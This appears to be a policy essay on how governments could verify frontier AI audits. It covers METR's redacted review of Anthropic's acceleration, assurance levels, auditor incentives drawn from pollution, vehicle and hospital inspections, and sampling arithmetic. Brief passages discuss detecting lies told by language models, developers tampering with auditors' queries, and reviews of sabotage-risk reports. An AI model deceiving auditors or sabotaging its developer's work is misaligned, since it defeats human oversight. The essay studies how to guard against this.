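METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of the data, which also includes measurements from training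 and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and its team was not unanimous. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

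The public part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

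An outside expert can examine that reasoning and repeat some of it with released models. But Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, and that the unreleased models rule this out. Nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased models unless the company allows it.

Anthropic redacted most of the rest of the case, which it says could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, and Bot Mutiny lists the contents as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need this information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion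 on it.

None of this suggests that METR was wrong. It disclosed that the redactions mattered, and it used its access to catch something the public could not have seen. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report described exceeding a factor of 2 as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "about two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

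But a government would have had no way to find this out if METR had missed it or kept quiet. An evaluator may also have reasons to keep quiet. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships with developers influenced the design of the process, which included an option for companies to leave silently. Some supporting details were also cut from that report before publication without notice to readers, because METR had judged them not important enough to its conclusions. That decision may have been fair, but readers can't assess it.

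The UK House of Commons business committee has since tried to see the evidence. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy could justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee with a duty to scrutinise it.

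Byrne is right that publication and confidential disclosure are different requests, and a law could require only confidential disclosure. Even a full copy would be hard for the committee to assess. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The committee would need advisers who could judge whether METR's interpretation was reasonable.

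Giving the auditor the unredacted report partly remedies the problem of redaction. METR received unredacted versions when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also had the redacted draft, so it could compare the two. Its review of a later report included a synopsis of the redactions (METR, 2026). This gives readers some protection against a developer that hides bad news behind claims of secrecy, but it doesn't help a government that doubts the auditor, because the check depends on that same auditor.

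### AI Assurance Levels

A government could at least require auditors to state how much their audits can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses one system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation.

- **AAL-1** represents the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
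- **AAL-2** requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

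The levels would prevent a common misunderstanding. If an AAL-1 audit finds no problem with L4, a minister should read this as "we found nothing wrong, assuming that Larkfield told the truth". No auditor can drop that assumption entirely until AAL-4 becomes feasible, so until then a private body can't meet a legal requirement to guarantee a developer's honesty.

An assurance level describes what the auditor can establish about the developer, but it doesn't cover how well a government can check the auditor. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. If that happened, the state would still know less than the evaluators, and the gap might even widen. An AAL-3 audit would draw on more secret material than an AAL-1 audit, so the public report could leave out more of the reasons for its conclusions.

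Brundage and colleagues suggest sending full, unredacted reports to regulators in some cases. This should be the norm for adequacy judgements. They also suggest that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. An agency can verify some of those conditions without repeating the audit, such as whether Larkfield has replaced the version of L4 that the auditor examined.

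### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Developers often resist giving outsiders access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more questions (data) or more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access, data and computing power across three tasks.

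In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers used 1,650 small models they had trained themselves. More data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. An agency checking a statistical claim like this may therefore do well with ordinary access to the model and a large budget for data and computing power.

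In the second task, the auditor had to decide, for each question, whether a dishonest developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. Access was decisive, and access to the model's early layers, which process the input first, helped most. The same trick could defeat a back-check of L4. If Larkfield secretly altered the agency's questions before they reached the model, the agency would receive reassuring answers, and sending more questions could just produce more of them.

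In the third task, the auditor looked for lies told by four large language models. Access to one layer of the models' internal activity was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When the auditor faced kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on, more computing power helped, but deeper access didn't always. This matters because the deceptions that worry regulators most may be ones nobody has seen before.

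The experiments are much simpler than a real audit. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the researchers knew the right answers when they trained their auditors, but a real agency would not know them. Other methods might also do better with the same resources. So the results are a poor guide to exactly how much access an agency should demand for L4, though they do support writing different access rights for different purposes. An agency may need only ordinary query access and enough money for many queries to repeat an auditor's measurements, but it will probably need access to the model's internals to check that Larkfield is showing it the real model.

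## Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor

An agency can repeat only part of an auditor's work, so the auditor also needs good reasons to be honest about the rest. If Larkfield picks and pays the auditor for L4, the auditor's next contract depends on pleasing Larkfield. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in this experiment hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000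 rupees (about $200), while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

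1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

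Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings for these particles fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

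Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. They still reported too many readings just under the limit, so the reform didn't end false reporting. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked merely by attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it falls by almost half if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved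 its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where punishment was likely. The FRONTIER Act lists no penalty for failing an IVO's benchmark, so better incentives could make the IVO's reports more truthful without making L4 any safer.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have weaker evidence about two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, after falling until then. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Neither result comes from random assignment, so something else could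 explain them.

For the rest, Duflo and colleagues rely on economic reasoning. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can pocket the extra money. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random will cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work. A government that adopts only one part, such as a central fund, shouldn't expect the results that Gujarat got from all four.

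The experiment is most relevant to AI work that resembles taking a pollution reading. An agency could randomly assign laboratories to run a benchmark on L4, repeat a fifth of the tasks and pay more for accurate results. It couldn't pay an IVO for judging adequacy accurately, because it would have no true value to compare the judgement with. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. Where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year, which would suit frontier AI.

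### What competition does to inspectors

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to raise standards, and a Fortune article (2026) argues that independent verification could become a trusted signal, as financial audits did. Research on vehicle inspection gives reason to doubt that competition will raise standards when the customer mainly wants to pass.

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, so a garage can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for each car's model, age, mileage and location. The average pass rate was 93%, so this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars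 that would otherwise fail.

The study is observational, but its details suggest that competition raised pass rates by making garages more lenient. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had rivals nearby. Competition raised pass rates for models from 2000 and earlier, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but had almost no effect on newer ones. New garages, which had to win customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

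A first competitor may do far more damage than a later one. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles as new firms entered some of these markets. When a competitor arrived, the chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so about half as many cars failed. The effect was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival. Air pollution recorded at nearby monitors also rose by about 20%. Barahona and colleagues think one more competitor made so little difference in New York because garages there already had many.

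An IVO's customer also wants to pass, and much of the harm from a wrong certificate would fall on other people. But Larkfield has more reason than a driver to want an accurate answer, since a disaster involving L4 could ruin the company. Competition could well make IVOs faster and improve their methods for finding faults that would hurt Larkfield's sales. But the vehicle studies suggest that competition will make IVOs more lenient about dangers that fall mainly on strangers, and two IVOs may be enough for this to begin.

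The results for newer cars also suggest that a developer's choice of auditor would do the least harm on tests that officials can easily repeat. An agency could let Larkfield choose who runs such a benchmark, but it should be much more reluctant to let Larkfield choose who judges whether L4's safeguards are adequate.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Large technology companies in the EU already choose and pay their own auditors under the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, excludes auditors that have recently sold the company other services related to the audited matters, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but an auditor still needs the company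 to rehire it to earn next year's fee.

The European Commission investigates the same companies itself. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million because its paid blue checkmark misled users, its ad archive was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had announced preliminary findings on all three points in July 2024, about four months before platforms published their first audit reports, so it didn't need those reports to identify the breaches. The auditors could also read the Commission's findings before their own reports came out.

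For this reason, the X case can't show whether an auditor chosen by a platform would expose a breach no regulator had noticed. A fair test would compare an auditor's conclusion on one legal duty with the Commission's later decision on the same duty and period, using only breaches the Commission hadn't made public when the auditor reported. Anyone who cites these audits as a precedent for AI should ask for that comparison first.

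### Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

An evaluator's owners can change after a government has chosen it. In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had approved Scale as its first outside evaluator. That June, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The deal gave Meta a large stake in a company that might be asked to test Meta's models or those of its competitors, though it doesn't show that any of Scale's tests were biased. A licence or contract should require a new review whenever an evaluator's ownership changes.

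Staff and donors can create conflicts too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, have close ties to the AI industry. The head of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

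Such ties can create bias but don't prove it. Many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them inside AI companies, so barring everyone who has worked at one would exclude much of the available expertise. A law could instead require a waiting period before someone audits a former employer, and forbid auditors to discuss jobs with a developer during an audit.

Some evaluators refuse payment. AVERI, a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, took none for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free model credits from several developers, including DeepMind. Evaluators need to run the models, but a public fund could pay for this instead.

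Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to give it access again. METR has acknowledged this pressure, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with it. For an organisation that depends on seeing unreleased models, losing access may be worse than losing a fee. Public funding would therefore solve only part of the problem if Larkfield could still decide which auditors to admit. The law should give the chosen auditor a right of access that Larkfield can't withdraw.

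A client can also influence what the public learns. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a company that sells hiring software. HireVue controlled the release of the results, and reports about them conflicted. The White House accord does little to prevent such problems. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm might audit safety controls it had helped design. Desai's own company sells AI audits and could gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these rules.

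### Letting the developer choose

There are good practical reasons to let developers choose their auditors. Larkfield can hire an auditor within weeks, knows which specialists are needed to audit its model, and may share more with an auditor it trusts. The government doesn't need a new office to match auditors with companies, and no politician can send a hostile auditor to a company that has criticised the administration.

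Supporters also argue that reputation will keep auditors honest. If an IVO became known for worthless certificates, customers and investors would ignore them, and it would have little to sell. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat. They add that reputation should work better in markets with only a few auditors, as frontier AI is likely to have, although recent US experience suggests that even very concentrated markets need a regulator. In credit rating, for example, Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that bond ratings rose after a third agency entered a market in which bond issuers paid for the ratings.

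Reputation also depends on people finding out about mistakes. A careless IVO could pass ten dangerous models and keep an excellent record for years if nobody happened to exploit them. Developers would learn much sooner which IVOs were lenient, because they would see the draft findings and the bills. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

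### Assigning auditors and pooling the fees

MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". This addresses selection, the more important half of the problem. In New York, the state fixed the fee but let drivers choose the garage, so garages competed on leniency instead of price. If an agency assigned the auditor and set the fee, Larkfield could pay the bill without having much influence over the result.

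The simplest method is a lottery among licensed auditors with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The lottery would also make it harder for an administration to pick a hostile auditor. Larkfield could object to an auditor partly owned by a competitor, for example, but not to one with a reputation for strictness. A term of two or three years would give the auditor time to learn how the company works.

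Assignment will be harder if there are few auditors. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. If two of the five had conflicts of interest and another had no biologists, the lottery for L4 would have only two entrants. The agency would also have to know enough about each auditor to match it with suitable work.

Barahona and colleagues would go further and give each local market for vehicle inspection to a single company, chosen by public tender, so that companies compete for the contract rather than for individual drivers. For frontier AI, this would mean that one organisation judged every developer, with no rival to contradict it. Their alternative, assigning each driver to one of several stations, is a better model for AI because it prevents shopping for a lenient inspector but keeps a second opinion available.

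A levy could pay for all this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. A company that spent $100 billion would contribute $50 million. The fund would grow as the industry spent more, and it could pay for back-checks that no developer would commission.

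Developers shouldn't hold a majority on the fund's board, because whoever controls the fund becomes the auditors' real client. The levy would also be fairer if it were based on total spending on AI development, including rent for computing power, rather than on capital spending. A developer that rents its computing power may record little capital spending while training very capable models.

For adequacy judgements, the best-supported arrangement is to assign auditors by lottery and pay them from a levy. No one has tried this on frontier AI, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. A government could begin with the largest developers and compare the assigned auditors' findings with those of auditors the developers had chosen.

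### Changing the auditor every few years

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same company. It gives friendships less time to form, and a new auditor may notice what the last one missed. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended it for audits of company accounts around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but their recommendation did not become law.

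Gujarat's rotation rule barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still gave false passes for 29% of readings. An auditor who must leave one plant still needs to win business from others. Rotation also has greater drawbacks in frontier AI, because each new auditor must learn complicated internal systems and a small market could soon run out of qualified replacements. Rotation makes more sense combined with assigning auditors for fixed terms than as a reform on its own.

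### Making insurers bear the risk

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An IVO that underestimates the danger from L4 may lose some reputation, but an insurer would have to pay claims with its own capital. The insurer would therefore have reason to hire a demanding auditor and to charge Larkfield more if its safeguards were weak.

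A LawAI blog post explains why insurers may invest in safety that their customers neglect. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. The owner gains nothing from that, but a company that insures the whole street does, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly fund research on safeguards that all of them could use.

However, insurers would have to be able to judge the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that they often can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* is more hopeful about insurance but says that there are still no sophisticated risk models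 for frontier AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

Catastrophes pose a deeper problem, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster gave L4 an expected loss of $2 billion. If Larkfield's policy paid at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected payout would be only $5 million, so its financial incentive to prevent the disaster would be 1/400 as large as the public's.

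Trout (2024) would have the government, rather than private insurers, cover such losses and charge developers according to their risk. Officials would then need to measure the risk themselves, and Trout accepts that even a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe. Private insurance is better suited to large losses that insurers could still pay, such as a cyberattack that costs $500 million. Developers would also have to buy it from companies they don't own. Otherwise, Larkfield could set up its own insurer and choose its auditor that way.

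### Paying auditors to be vigilant

A government could also change what it pays auditors for. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) uses game theory to compare two schemes for paying private regulators of AI. The first pays a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. This is attractive when unsafe behaviour is common, but a regulator that got every company to behave safely would earn nothing.

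Under the second scheme, called "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company the regulator oversees. A good regulator then keeps its income when companies are safe. But it may lose the payment over something it had little chance of detecting, so a fair scheme would take the money back only when a competent auditor should have found the problem.

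The scheme works only if the government finds enough mistakes. Suppose an agency pays an IVO $5 million, and the IVO can save $2 million by doing careless work that misses a serious fault in L4. If the agency has a 20% chance of finding the fault, the IVO expects to lose only $1 million, which is less than it saves. To make carelessness unprofitable, the agency would have to pay more than $10 million or raise its chance of finding the fault above 40%.

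## Supervising and licensing the auditors

An agency can take back a careless auditor's pay only if it discovers the carelessness. Two American systems have long checked for it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, has sent government inspectors into hospitals that private inspectors had just passed, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit company accounts. Both rely on sampling, which works much better for thousands of hospitals than for six AI developers.

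### Private inspectors of American hospitals

A hospital that wants Medicare payments must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can either have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats it as meeting the federal conditions, which is called "deemed status". In fiscal year 2021, 82% of hospitals qualified through an accreditor, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, accredited 2,922 of them.

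An accreditor resembles an IVO because the hospital chooses and pays it and the government approves it. But its decision has a direct legal effect that an IVO's report under the FRONTIER Act would lack. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) states that accreditors profit from performing "the inherently governmental function of regulating healthcare providers". The procurement rule doesn't prevent this, since accreditors work for hospitals and Congress authorised the arrangement by statute.

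CMS supervises accreditors in two ways. Before approving one, it compares the accreditor's standards with Medicare's, watches some inspections, and examines the staff's qualifications and the organisation's finances. An approval lasts six years at most. CMS has also tested the results, using a sample of hospitals:

1. The accreditor inspects a hospital and reports its findings.
2. Within 60 days, state inspectors carry out a full inspection of their own without knowing what the accreditor found.
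3. CMS compares the two reports. If the state found a serious deficiency and the accreditor reported nothing comparable, CMS counts it as missed.
4. The hospital loses its deemed status and stays under state supervision until it complies.

The "disparity rate" is the number of re-inspections that reveal at least one missed deficiency, divided by all re-inspections.

### What the second inspections found

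In the early 2000s, state inspectors conducting these second inspections found deficiencies at 157 of 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited. The Joint Commission had missed deficiencies at 123 of those 157, according to American Medical News (2004). It missed 167 of 241 serious deficiencies, the Associated Press reported. Many concerned fire safety, but others involved substandard care. These figures come from GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). The Joint Commission objected that GAO's method was incomplete and didn't assess its overall performance. GAO replied that it had set out to study only one aspect of how accreditors detect deficiencies.

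The most recent published rates are no better. In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors re-inspected 99 hospitals and found serious deficiencies at 48. Accreditors had missed at least one of these deficiencies at 42 hospitals, a disparity rate of 42% (42 of 99). The rate was 45% (18 of 40) between October 2019 and 4 March 2020, when CMS suspended re-inspections because of the pandemic.

CMS warns that a high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean an accreditor is performing badly. A single miss counts against the whole inspection, even if the accreditor found everything else. A problem may also have arisen between the two visits, and state inspectors can make mistakes. But even if half of the misses in 2019 were unfair, accreditors would have overlooked a serious problem at about one hospital in five.

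CMS had this information but made little visible use of it when renewing accreditors' approvals. From fiscal year 2011 to 2021, it renewed approvals 43 times, denied none and made none conditional. For years it also scored accreditors on matters such as whether they notified hospitals on time and kept accurate inspection schedules. Between 2017 and 2019, average scores on the measures it has since retired ranged from 85% to 99%. CMS later recognised that such measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors inspected. An AI agency could make the same mistake if it graded IVOs on submitting their six-monthly reports on time.

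Under a rule that takes effect in June 2027, government staff will accompany an accreditor's inspectors and score their work instead of inspecting the hospital again, and an accreditor that scores badly will have to publish a plan to improve (CMS, 2026). This avoids arguments about what changed in 60 days and spares the hospital a second inspection. But inspectors who know an official is watching will probably take more care than usual. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI agency could watch some of an auditor's work and also repeat some of it without warning.

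### Accreditors that also sell advice

GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) reports that an affiliate of the Joint Commission has sold consulting to hospitals since 1986. Other accreditors also sell consulting, including mock inspections. CMS (2026) found that accreditors often provided this consulting just before an inspection.

Such advice can improve patient care, as CMS acknowledges, but hospitals can buy it from consultants who don't also decide whether the hospitals pass. Accreditors have defended the practice by pointing to firewalls between their consulting and accreditation businesses. CMS replied that firewalls may not be enough. In 2024 it proposed to ban accreditors from advising a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a later one, or in response to a complaint. The final rule restricts paid consulting, including the use and timing of mock inspections,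 and bars an accreditor's staff from taking part in inspections of any hospital in which they have an interest.

The case for a complete ban is stronger in AI. If an IVO rehearsed its biological tests with Larkfield, the company could train L4 on the rehearsal, and the model might then pass without being any safer. A ban would also be easier to introduce now, before IVOs come to depend on consulting income.

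### What the PCAOB inspects

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal. It inspects firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB says that its inspections aren't designed to cover all of a firm's audits or to find every deficiency in the ones it reviews. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because they look risky, and a few at random.

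The main measure is the share of reviewed audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of 64 audits, but it notes that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. This approach would suit AI well because a supervisor could establish that an IVO approved L4 based on too few tests, even though nobody may know for years whether L4 was safe.

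The four largest firms' combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Two smaller networks, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with PCAOB staff faulting 66% of the brokerage audits they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

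The sudden improvement at the largest firms is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved their work, or inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the 2025 results came from a mostly new board and inspection programme. The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it but then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant.

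Deficiency rates therefore can't establish whether inspection makes audits better, because firms may simply learn what inspectors look for, and the choice of risky audits for inspection changes from year to year. Auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately after a back-check, which is more direct evidence, although that comparison wasn't randomised either. An AI supervisor could avoid some of these problems by choosing part of its sample at random each year and checking that part in the same way every time. It could then spend the rest of its budget on whatever looked suspicious and still compare one year with the next.

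### Audits that nobody checks

New York City's Local Law 144 requires AI audits, but its supervision is very weak. Employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A city department enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

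In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that department's first two years of enforcement. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

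The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Complaints can't make up for this, because applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them. (The digital-rights group CDT adds that the law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much even where they follow it.)

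A supervisory agency that samples only published audits will not find models that were never audited. Frontier developers are few and well known, so the agency would notice if Larkfield had no auditor, but it might not notice a powerful model that Larkfield used internally and never mentioned to its auditor. The agency therefore needs its own way of learning which models exist, such as records of large training runs, before it checks the audits.

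### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a share *p* of audits is wrong, and a supervisor re-checks *n* audits chosen at random. Each re-checked audit is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one wrong audit is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The formula works well for hospitals. With 99 re-inspections, CMS would have a 63% chance of catching at least one bad inspection if only 1% were bad, and a 99% chance if 5% were. It could also estimate how common bad inspections are. A result of 42 out of 99 suggests a true rate between about 33% and 52%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

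Repeating a random sample of audits works poorly when there are only six frontier developers. If one of the six audits is wrong and the agency repeats one, it has a 17% chance of picking the faulty audit. Repeating two raises this to 33%. Even if two of the six are wrong, there is a 40% chance that repeating two will miss both. A minister should therefore take little reassurance from hearing that the agency repeated a third of all audits and found no errors.

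The agency could instead repeat part of every audit. Suppose each audit has 300 parts, such as test runs, checks of company records and interviews. If the agency repeats 50 parts of each of the six audits, it repeats 300 parts in total, as many as in one whole audit. The table compares the two approaches when one developer's audit contains errors and the other five are sound.

| Parts that are wrong in the bad audit | Chance of finding an error by repeating one whole audit | Chance of finding an error by repeating 50 parts of every audit |
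|---|---|---|
| 1 of 300 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 of 300 | 17% | 42% |
| 15 of 300 | 17% | 94% |

In this example, checking every audit is never worse than checking only some, given the same number of repeated parts, and it is far better when the auditor was careless throughout. It also gives auditors a reason to take care with every client, since every audit will be re-checked.

### Testing that conclusion

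If the audit of L4 contains one decisive error, such as a failed safeguard test that the auditor recorded as a pass, random re-checks will probably miss it under either approach in the table. The agency should therefore always repeat the parts of the audit that matter most to the auditor's conclusion, and sample at random only from the rest. The auditor's report must identify the parts that matter most, but the agency should also choose some itself in case the auditor has misjudged them.

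The calculation assumes that a re-check always reveals any error. If the agency's staff recognised only half of the errors they encountered, the 94% in the table would fall to about 73%. It could fall much further if they were re-checking a judgement about whether safeguards are adequate.

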